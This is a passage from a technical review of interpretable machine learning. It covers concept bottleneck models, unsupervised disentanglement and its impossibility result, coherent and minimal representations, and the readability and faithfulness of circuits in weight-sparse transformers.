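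Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on the labels. The table compares two of these models with one trained on the datasets' own labels. The faces task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes. The F1 score for the label ranges from 0 to 1.

| Data | Source of concept labels | F1 for the label | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
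| Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces | Dataset | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Dataset | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Debole and colleagues describe the concept score as an AUROC, but an AUROC of 0.25 would be much worse than guessing, so the score may use a different scale. The ranking is still informative. With CLIP's labels, the models predicted the final label about as well as with the datasets' own labels, though their concepts were far less accurate. On faces, the model with the least accurate concepts in the table had an F1 of 0.98.

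The leakage column measures how much better a simple classifier predicts the label from the learned concepts than from the true ones, starting with those least related to the label. The low values on birds are weak evidence against leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that the true bird concepts identify the species perfectly, so learned concepts have little room to do better, however much unrelated information they contain.

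Much less is known about whether the concepts that language models propose are relevant to the prediction. Debole and colleagues cite earlier work in which the lists included concepts that were irrelevant or impossible to show in a picture, yet still influenced the models' decisions. Accuracy is a poor guide to relevance because adding concepts can raise it even if they are meaningless. Published versions of these models used up to ten thousand concepts for birds, and they were less accurate when Debole and colleagues limited them to the 112 on the human-made list. The longer lists may have included useful concepts that people had left out, or they may simply have let more information from the image reach the prediction. Comparing each list with an equally long list of random words would help distinguish these explanations.

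## Can interpretable features be learned without labels for them?

Concept labels are expensive. Interpretable convolutional networks don't need labels for object parts, but they still need the category of each picture. Disentanglement methods are designed to work without any labels. They are based on the assumption that the data come from a few independent factors, such as the size, position and colour of an object in a picture. In a disentangled representation, each dimension corresponds to one factor, so a person could change the value of one dimension, watch how the picture changes and name the factor.

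### Compressing pictures into a few numbers

Most of the methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder turns each picture $x$ into, say, ten normal distributions, one per dimension, each with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The program draws a random number from each distribution, and the decoder produces an approximation of the picture from the ten numbers, $z$. Training rewards accurate approximations and penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

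β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number $\beta$ that the designer chooses. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr),$$

where the first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the picture, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ is from the standard normal $p$. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$. For one dimension, the divergence is $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. A dimension that ignores the picture has $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and costs nothing. One that records a value precisely, with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, costs about 2.3, or 9.2 if $\beta = 4$. Raising $\beta$ therefore forces the network to spend its dimensions on whatever improves the picture most.

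According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), this limit on capacity also encourages the dimensions to be independent, but it makes the rebuilt pictures less accurate. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) found that the features were entangled if $\beta$ was too low or too high. It also found that the quality of the rebuilt pictures was a poor guide to disentanglement, so a designer without labels has no obvious way to find the right value of $\beta$.

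### Making the generator reveal its code

InfoGAN takes a different route. It extends the generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Nothing in that contest makes any single number meaningful. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, therefore split the generator's input into ordinary noise $z$ and a short code $c$, and rewarded the generator for making the code recoverable from the picture. If $V(D,G)$ is the usual objective, which the discriminator $D$ maximises and the generator $G$ minimises, the new one is

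$$V(D,G) - \lambda\, I\bigl(c;\,G(z,c)\bigr).$$

The mutual information $I$ is hard to compute, so training instead raises a lower bound on it. Another network, $Q$, predicts the code $c$ from the picture $x$, and the bound is the average of $\log Q(c|x)$ plus the entropy of the code. For a code with ten equally likely values, the entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The bound is $2.30 - 2.30 = 0$ if $Q$ gives all ten values equal probability, and 2.30 if $Q$ always predicts the correct value with certainty. On handwritten digits, the bound quickly reached 2.30.

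The ten values of this code mostly corresponded to the ten digits. Once Chen and colleagues had matched each value to a digit, the code classified digits with a 5% error rate. Two continuous codes controlled the slant and width of the digits. On computer-generated faces, the codes controlled the direction and elevation of the head, the lighting, and the width of the face, which nobody had labelled in earlier work. The method learned these features without labels, but the researchers knew that there were ten digits and gave the code ten values. They also judged for themselves what each code meant, by varying one code at a time and looking at the pictures.

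### Why the data cannot identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can disentangle arbitrary data without further assumptions. The reason is easiest to see with two factors. Let $z_1$ be the size of an object and $z_2$ its brightness, both independent with a standard normal distribution. Now rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

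$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so $\hat{z}_1$ and $\hat{z}_2$ are also independent standard normals. But increasing the size by 1 raises both $\hat{z}_1$ and $\hat{z}_2$ by 0.71, and increasing the brightness by 1 lowers $\hat{z}_1$ and raises $\hat{z}_2$ by the same amount.

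Suppose one program draws pictures from $z_1$ and $z_2$, and another starts with $\hat{z}_1$ and $\hat{z}_2$, rotates them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and then draws pictures the same way. Their outputs have identical distributions, so a method given only the pictures can't distinguish the two programs. Its representation must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors.

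The general theorem covers any number $d > 1$ of independent factors, with joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ give $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$ even though every output of $f$ depends on every factor, meaning $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \ne 0$ almost everywhere for all $i$ and $j$.

The proof reduces every case to the normal one by converting each factor to a standard normal, rotating the result and converting it back. Suppose two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with values 0.5 and 0.9. They convert to normal values of 0 and 1.28, which rotation turns into −0.91 and 0.91. Converting back gives 0.18 and 0.82. If only the first factor changes, from 0.5 to 0.9, the same steps give 0.50 and 0.97, so both numbers change.

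InfoGAN's extra term has the same problem. Scrambling two independent continuous codes with such a function $f$ before they enter the generator changes neither the distribution of the pictures nor the mutual information. If InfoGAN finds slant and width, the cause must be something else, such as the design of the networks or the simple form of $Q$.

### What 12,000 models showed

Real data might still have a structure that existing methods exploit. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six VAE-based methods on seven datasets of mostly toy-like images with known true factors. They trained each method on each dataset with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the random choices in training, for a total of more than 12,000 models.

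One of their six measures of disentanglement was the mutual information gap. For each factor, it takes the two dimensions that contain the most information about the factor and divides the difference between those two amounts by the factor's entropy. If the best dimension gives 80% of the information needed to determine size and the next gives 30%, the gap is 0.5. In the rotated example, both dimensions contain the same amount of information about size, so the gap is 0.

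The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one. Computing any of these scores requires the true factors, so a designer without labels cannot use them to find the best runs. Scores that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models.

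Locatello and colleagues also tested whether settings chosen on data with known factors would work elsewhere. They compared a model with the chosen settings to one picked at random. When only the seed changed, the chosen settings did at least as well 81% of the time. This fell to 59% on a different dataset, and to 55%, little better than chance, when the measure also changed.

Most of the methods use a penalty to make the randomly drawn numbers $z$ uncorrelated, and this worked. But people normally use the means $\mu$ as the representation, and the correlations among the means generally grew as the penalty became stronger. The study also found no reliable sign that disentangled representations reduce the number of examples needed to learn a new task, though Locatello and colleagues warn that few of their models were well disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled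 Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

### What extra information can do

The theorem applies to methods that use only separate pictures and assume nothing about how the factors produced them. A little more information can be enough to find the correct representation. Suppose two pictures show the same object at the same brightness, but its size is 1 unit larger in the second. Only one number changes in the correct representation, while both change by 0.71 in the rotated one. A method that uses the fact that exactly one factor differs between the pictures can therefore reject the rotated version, even without a label for which factor it is.

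Video can supply similar information, because an object usually keeps its shape from one frame to the next while its position changes. An intervention can too, such as when a robot pushes an object and nothing else moves. Locatello and colleagues recommend using grouped examples, time series and interaction. Chen and colleagues object that such groupings are generally unavailable. People also have to know how the data arose, so this is still supervision, though a weaker form than labels.

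Another option is to assume more about how the factors combine. A model is identifiable if enough data would determine it, apart from harmless differences such as the order of its dimensions. The classic result concerns linear independent component analysis, and Comon proved it in 1994. Suppose that the data are $x = As$, where $A$ is an invertible square matrix and the factors $s_i$ are independent, with at most one of them normally distributed. If $x = A's'$ is another description of the same kind, then

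$$A' = A\,P\,D,$$

where $P$ only reorders the factors and $D$ only rescales them. The data therefore determine every factor except for its order, scale and sign.

A short argument shows why this works for two factors spread evenly around zero, each with variance 1. One can first stretch the data until they are uncorrelated with variance 1 in every direction, which leaves only a rotation unknown (and possibly a reflection). Now look along a direction at angle $\theta$, where $y = s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta$. The excess kurtosis, $E[y^4]-3$, measures one way in which a distribution departs from a normal one. For evenly spread factors it is

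$$-1.2\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta).$$

The excess kurtosis is −1.2 along either factor and −0.6 halfway between them, so a program can find the factors by searching for the directions in which the data look least normal. If both factors are normal, the excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, and this search cannot find them.

However, pictures are not linear mixtures of their factors, since moving a square to the right does not add a fixed pattern of pixels. When mixtures can be nonlinear, the construction in the impossibility theorem scrambles uniformly distributed factors as easily as normally distributed ones. Locatello and colleagues note that the factors are generally not identifiable in this case, but that data ordered in time can make them identifiable again.

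Restrictions on the decoder may also help. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) derives conditions under which the distribution of the data splits into one independent part per dimension. These conditions apply to the decoder's Jacobian, the table of how fast each pixel changes with each dimension. A VAE whose encoder treats the noise in each dimension separately encourages them, but only on average, which would explain why such models often disentangle but don't do so reliably.

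### Features that cover neighbouring data

Some recent designs require a property that might make features readable, without trying to recover the true factors. In *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) propose coherence, an idea taken from cells in animal brains that respond when the head points in a certain range of directions. Coherence requires that the examples a feature responds to be neighbours, whereas sparsity penalties limit only how many there are, so they can be unrelated.

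The method, COH, works with a table of non-negative numbers, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. For a feature $j$, the program finds the weighted average $\psi_j$ of the examples $r_i$ that activate it, and then measures how widely they scatter around that average:

$$\text{Var}_j = \sum_i v_i\,\lVert r_i - \psi_j\rVert^2, \qquad v_i = \frac{M_{ij}^2}{\sum_k M_{kj}^2}.$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the response of feature $j$ to example $i$, and the program measures distances relative to the average distance between examples. If a feature responds equally to two examples, its variance is 0.25 when they are the average distance apart and 0.09 when they are 0.6 times that distance apart. In the image experiments, training penalised variances above 0.1, focusing on the largest. The same rule applies to the features that one example activates. A further term requires every example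 to match at least one feature and every feature to match at least one example.

Gaukstad and colleagues prove that if all these quantities are below some $\epsilon$, and averaging does not push points further apart, then the cloud of examples and the cloud of features have the same large-scale shape and can differ only in details smaller than about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, this limit is 0.39 times the average distance, so the match is fairly coarse.

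The first real images were handwritten sixes rotated to 72 angles, which an autoencoder with 256 features learned to compress. Gaukstad and colleagues call a feature tuned if its responses concentrate around one angle, with a score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equal responses 120 degrees apart would score 0.5. With COH, all the features were tuned, compared with 63% under a sparsity penalty and 44% with neither, and the reconstruction error hardly changed. Many features each cover an arc of the circle, so this differs from disentanglement, which would give the angle a dimension of its own.

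With two digits, 3 and 7, the result again depended on the random seed. In some runs the digits formed separate circles, and in others they merged into one, so a feature showed the angle but not the digit. Both solutions are coherent. The table gives averages over ten seeds. A feature counts as belonging to one digit if that digit accounts for more than 75% of its activity.

| Training | Tuned to an angle | Belongs to one digit | Reconstruction error |
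|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20% | 6% | 0.009 |
| Sparsity | 35% | 9% | 0.008 |
| COH | 26% | 45% | 0.009 |
| COH with stronger sparsity | 99% | 92% | 0.014 |

The combination in the last row worked reliably, but its error was clearly higher. Its sparsity penalty was also 20 times as strong as the one in the second row. In separate trials, raising the sparsity penalty tenfold without COH brought the share of features that belong to one digit to 57%, so some of the improvement probably comes from sparsity.

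Gaukstad and colleagues also trained a small version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, with 256 non-negative features for each of 2,000 words. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger language model, the ten words that activated each feature most and asked whether those words shared a category. It answered yes for an average of 87.6 of the 256 features with COH and for none without it. The small BERT filled in 52.4% of missing words correctly with COH and 53.3% without it.

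The accepted features included eight for years, eleven for numbers and a great many for verbs. A list of years is easy to recognise, but "past action verbs", the description of a feature whose top words include "lost", "filmed" and "entered", is much less informative. Two thirds of the features failed even this test, and Gaukstad and colleagues advise caution about the model's count. They did not try the usual alternative, a sparsity penalty on the words, so it is unclear how much better coherence is.

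### Keeping only what prediction needs

Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, look for the smallest representation that still predicts an outcome. Their method, DeepIn, needs labels for the outcome but not for the features. It puts a matrix $B$ in front of an ordinary network $g$, so that the prediction is $g(Bx)$. Each row of $B$ defines one dimension of the representation as a weighted sum of the inputs, and each column holds the weights of one input. Training minimises

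$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda_1\sum_k \lVert B_{k\cdot}\rVert + \lambda_2\sum_j \lVert B_{\cdot j}\rVert + \lambda_3\,\rho(g),$$

where $B_{k\cdot}$ is a row, $B_{\cdot j}$ is a column and $\rho(g)$ measures the size of the network. Because the penalties apply to whole rows and columns, they tend to remove them completely. A row of zeros removes a dimension, and a column of zeros removes an input.

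Tan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and strong enough signals, the method almost certainly finds the right number of dimensions, inputs and network weights. In a simulation with 200 inputs and five true dimensions, the method kept 4.4 dimensions on average. It kept 96% of the relevant inputs and 1% of the irrelevant ones.

The results on real data were more mixed. The Alzheimer's data come from 295 people, and the task is to predict a mental ability score from the activity of 192 genes. The blog data concern the number of comments on a post.

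| Data | Inputs | Inputs kept | Dimensions kept | Ordinary network | DeepIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 192 | 139 | 138 | error 0.431 | error 0.416 |
| Blog comments | 280 | 31 | 11 | error 0.424 | error 0.363 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 457 | 332 | accuracy 95.8% | accuracy 97.3% |
| Clothing images | 784 | 716 | 461 | accuracy 88.7% | accuracy 89.2% |

Limiting the dimensions did not reduce accuracy on any of these datasets. Tan and colleagues report 30% lower error for Alzheimer's disease, but that is relative to other methods that select inputs. The difference from an ordinary network is well within the variation between runs.

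A minimal representation can also be far from readable. An analyst could perhaps study 11 weighted sums of 31 facts about a blog post, but hardly 138 sums of 139 genes, and in both cases an opaque network then processes the sums. The rotation problem applies here too, since rotating $Bx$ and having $g$ rotate it back leaves the predictions unchanged. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that $B$ is not identifiable and add rules, such as giving every row length 1, to single out one version. These rules make statistical tests possible but do not favour directions that a person would recognise.

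The tests are useful because they give a p-value for each input. DeepIn selected 64 genes in all the repeated runs, but three of them had a p-value of 1.0000, so even consistent selection is weak evidence that a gene matters.

### Whether people can use the features

None of the experiments described so far in this section measured whether people other than the researchers could understand the features. Chen and colleagues judged their own codes, and Gaukstad and colleagues used formulas and a language model. Tan and colleagues describe their highlighted strokes and sleeves as intuitive but report no test with readers.

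Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested interpretability with human participants in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. They knew of no earlier work that had compared measures of disentanglement with human understanding. Each participant saw two pictures from the same model and had to adjust controls for the first picture's dimensions until it was close enough to the second. They expected people to do this faster and more reliably if they understood what each control did.

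For one test they used curves whose true factors they knew:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5).$$

The five numbers are the slope and height of a line and the size, frequency and phase of a wave. One model had these as its controls, while an ordinary autoencoder learned five of its own. On these curves and on simple shapes, performance distinguished disentangled models from entangled ones much more reliably than performance on a simpler task, in which people guessed the value of one hidden dimension. On handwritten digits, where nobody knows the true factors, the results suggested that methods that improve disentanglement on artificial data also make models easier for people to understand.

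This is the best support here for the original hope, though it concerns small models with few dimensions. It also tests whether people can control a picture, not whether they can follow a decision. People can sometimes match the target by trial and error, so Ross and colleagues also ran smaller studies in which participants thought aloud. What the participants said agreed with the measurements.

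## Do sparse connections make a transformer readable?

Disentanglement methods restrict what a model's units respond to. Some designers of language models have instead restricted how the units interact, by making neurons compete or by removing most of the connections between them. These models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. Two kinds of layer alternate, each reading from the channels and adding its results back to them. An attention layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time, and each of its neurons responds to a weighted sum of the channels.

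In a dense transformer, where nearly all the weights are nonzero, many neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons.

A layer can store three features in two neurons by representing them as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. If only one feature occurs at a time, later layers can identify it, even though all three features change the first neuron's value. If the first two occur together, their sum is (0.5, 0.87), the opposite of the third, so the features interfere. When features rarely occur together, a network gains more from the extra feature than it loses through interference.

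### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition by changing the function that MLP neurons apply to their weighted sums. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by its share of a total over the whole layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

With four neurons, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron passes almost unchanged, but one spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size.

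SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then followed SoLU with a normalisation step, which subtracts the average of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. With this step, SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size, up to 50 billion weights.

Some of the researchers judged whether neurons were interpretable by looking at passages where each neuron responded strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and accepted it if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, they accepted 42% and 33%. They judged only 60 neurons from each model, so the gap in the largest model could easily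 be chance.

The normalisation step may also undo part of the restriction. It turns both (0.1, 0.3) and (1, 3) into (−1, 1), so a feature that SoLU has shrunk can regain its size before it reaches the next layer. Elhage and colleagues inspected the values before normalisation, where such a feature is hard to see. They concluded that SoLU might make some features easier to read by hiding others. They later became more pessimistic about their test too, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to several others when weakly active.

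Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, went further and trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons still responded to mixtures of features, because training minimizes loss and a mixed neuron can give a lower loss. Suppose four features are equally common, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other cases, and its average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to the first two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

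Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot produce a language model whose neurons each represent one feature. They turned to a post-hoc method, sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a trained model's activity with a longer list of rarely active features. However, their argument depends on neurons being scarce, and a network with a fixed number of connections can have many more neurons if each one has only a few connections.

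### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. At every training step, they adjusted the weights, then kept only the largest ones in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and typically reached its final value halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

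The number of nonzero weights is a hard constraint, but training determines which connections remain. The models also keep at most about a quarter of the values active at each place where a layer reads, computes or writes. The only dense part is a table that scores every possible next token from the latest token alone, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. The table is large but easy to interpret.

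To test whether sparse connections made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. The circuit's nodes are single neurons, attention channels, or points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

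The program learns an on-or-off switch for each node by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text, which removes any information the node carried about the particular input. This is called mean ablation. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which a model reaches if it always gives the correct token a probability of 86%.

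Gao and colleagues report that their circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task. A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs well when every node outside it is fixed at its average value, and necessary if fixing only the circuit's own nodes this way ruins performance.

### How one model closes a quotation

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

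1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks. Its value is positive for both kinds.
2. A second neuron in that layer records the type. Its value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. In a later attention layer, one channel reads the detector and uses it as a key, which determines how much weight each earlier token gets. Another channel reads the type and uses it as a value, which is the information to copy.
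4. The last token supplies a constant positive query. The layer multiplies the query by each key, so the opening mark gets the most weight and its type reaches the last token.
5. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

To illustrate the copying with invented numbers, suppose the last token's query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+9) \approx 0.94$. Suppose also that the other tokens have a value of 0. If the opening mark is double and has a value of +1, the last token receives about 0.94. If it is single and has a value of −1, the last token receives about −0.94.

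The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so the rest of the model uses them for other things. Some but not all of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the whole training text.

### Predicting a mistake

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. This works on short lists, but the average depends on the list's length as well as its nesting. Among ten tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1. Among forty tokens, two give only 0.05, so the circuit should wrongly close just one bracket when a nested list is long.

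Gao and colleagues tested this on the whole model and, as predicted, it used too few brackets to close long nested lists. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made mistakes on the same kind of input. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict errors they had not yet seen.

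Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand, choosing ones that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In the bracket circuit, they removed redundant parts and rescaled two nodes to compensate. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, was only partly interpretable. The team says in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

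### Circuit size, capability and cost

On average, the sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Making a model of fixed size sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, since those weights could be placed among more possible connections and there were fewer per neuron. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

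Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but about 60 trillion otherwise, and nonzero weights scattered across a matrix do not form dense blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect sparse models always to be less efficient and consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. In a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says he accepts the downside of needing a specially trained model because it makes the circuits clean.

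They hope instead to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to check whether the same circuits appear in dense models. They also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one. At each layer, a small network called a bridge translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. Training rewards matching the dense model's predictions even when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

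A researcher can then change one node in the sparse model, translate the change and apply it to the dense model. When Gao and colleagues changed the node for quotation type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar change had a weaker effect on another task, predicting a colon or a new line. These results show that the dense model's activity contains something that controls the type of mark, though the dense model may compute it differently from the sparse one.

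### Are the circuits faithful?

A circuit may perform its task but work differently from the whole model, since pruning can combine nodes in a way the model does not. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this by training sparse models on short stories in English. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model, held up for two of his three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

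He then pruned a model for a nonsense task. After a phrase with a male name, the circuit had to predict "is", and after a female name, "when". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the cases right. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. A small circuit that performs well is therefore weak evidence that the model itself performs the task that way.

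Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In one, the attention layer weighted every token equally, while in the whole model it gave most of the weight to the person's name. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to female names in the circuit but male names in the whole model.

Another task was to complete phrases such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. Drori pruned only on phrases with one male and one female name, where a circuit can be right either by copying the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On those phrases, the whole model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it evidently did not rely on the second rule. Many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero.

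Drori used a harsher form of pruning than Gao and colleagues, setting removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This usually gave smaller circuits, but he says that using averages might have given more faithful ones that needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. He says his results show a flaw in the pruning and reveal little about sparse training itself.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which says a circuit should keep working when each supposedly irrelevant node takes values from other inputs instead of one fixed average. They also successfully predicted the bracket errors, and this result does not share the weakness of the pruning tests because those errors occurred in the whole model.

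Deleting weights from a finished model does not seem to have the same effect as training with few weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports the results of pruning a vision transformer, which classifies images. With 70% or 90% of the weights removed, the circuits for individual classes contained fewer weights, but not a smaller share of those that remained. Among equally faithful circuits, those of four pruned models contained slightly more nodes than those of the dense model. The pruned models were much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models, so the results do not isolate the effect of sparse training.

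### Reading one weight at a time

Studying a single weight in the whole model avoids the problems of pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change. They give the most affected passages to a large language model, which writes up to 100 short programs that might describe them. One program checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

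To test a description $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in loss from removing the weight completely, $\Delta_f$ the rise that remains if the weight works only where $f$ applies, and $\Delta_{\neg f}$ the rise if it works only where $f$ does not apply. The score is

$$\min\left(1-\frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta},\; \frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}\right).$$

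If $\Delta = 0.0010$, $\Delta_f = 0.0001$ and $\Delta_{\neg f} = 0.0008$, the score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8. The weight counts as interpretable if the score is at least 0.75 and $f$ applies to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, "every token" would pass as a description.

The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passes only if its average score on ten new pieces of text is reliably high.

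| Model | Text used to write the description | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. These ranges match the results on one new text. The abstract of the current version gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the columns.

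Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so the dense model has about 5,000 weights for every 100 nonzero weights in the sparse model. By the strictest test, roughly 90 of those 100 weights remain unexplained in the sparse model, and roughly 4,900 of the 5,000 in the dense model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation, but this includes the parameters that are zero. Most of the weights that have an effect failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the descriptions mostly refer to a token and its neighbours, so they cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". The results also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions,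 although the sparse models always did better.

A description that passes testing shows when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. It can still reveal details that a label for the whole neuron would miss. For example, one neuron in the code model responds mainly to numbers, and several of its nine incoming weights matter for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits.

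### Do readable units have to cost so much?

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, describes a restriction that reduces the cost of computing. It replaces each MLP layer with a large pool of neurons, from which a gating network chooses a few for each token. In the basic version it chooses eight, and the output is

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{chosen}} g_i\, w_i^{\text{out}} \,(w_i^{\text{in}} \cdot z),$$

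where $z$ is the input, $g_i$ is the weight that the gating network gives to neuron $i$, and $w_i^{\text{in}}$ and $w_i^{\text{out}}$ are the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Once the gating network has made its choice, the layer only computes weighted sums, so a reader can write out its effect exactly. The reader still has to understand the choice.

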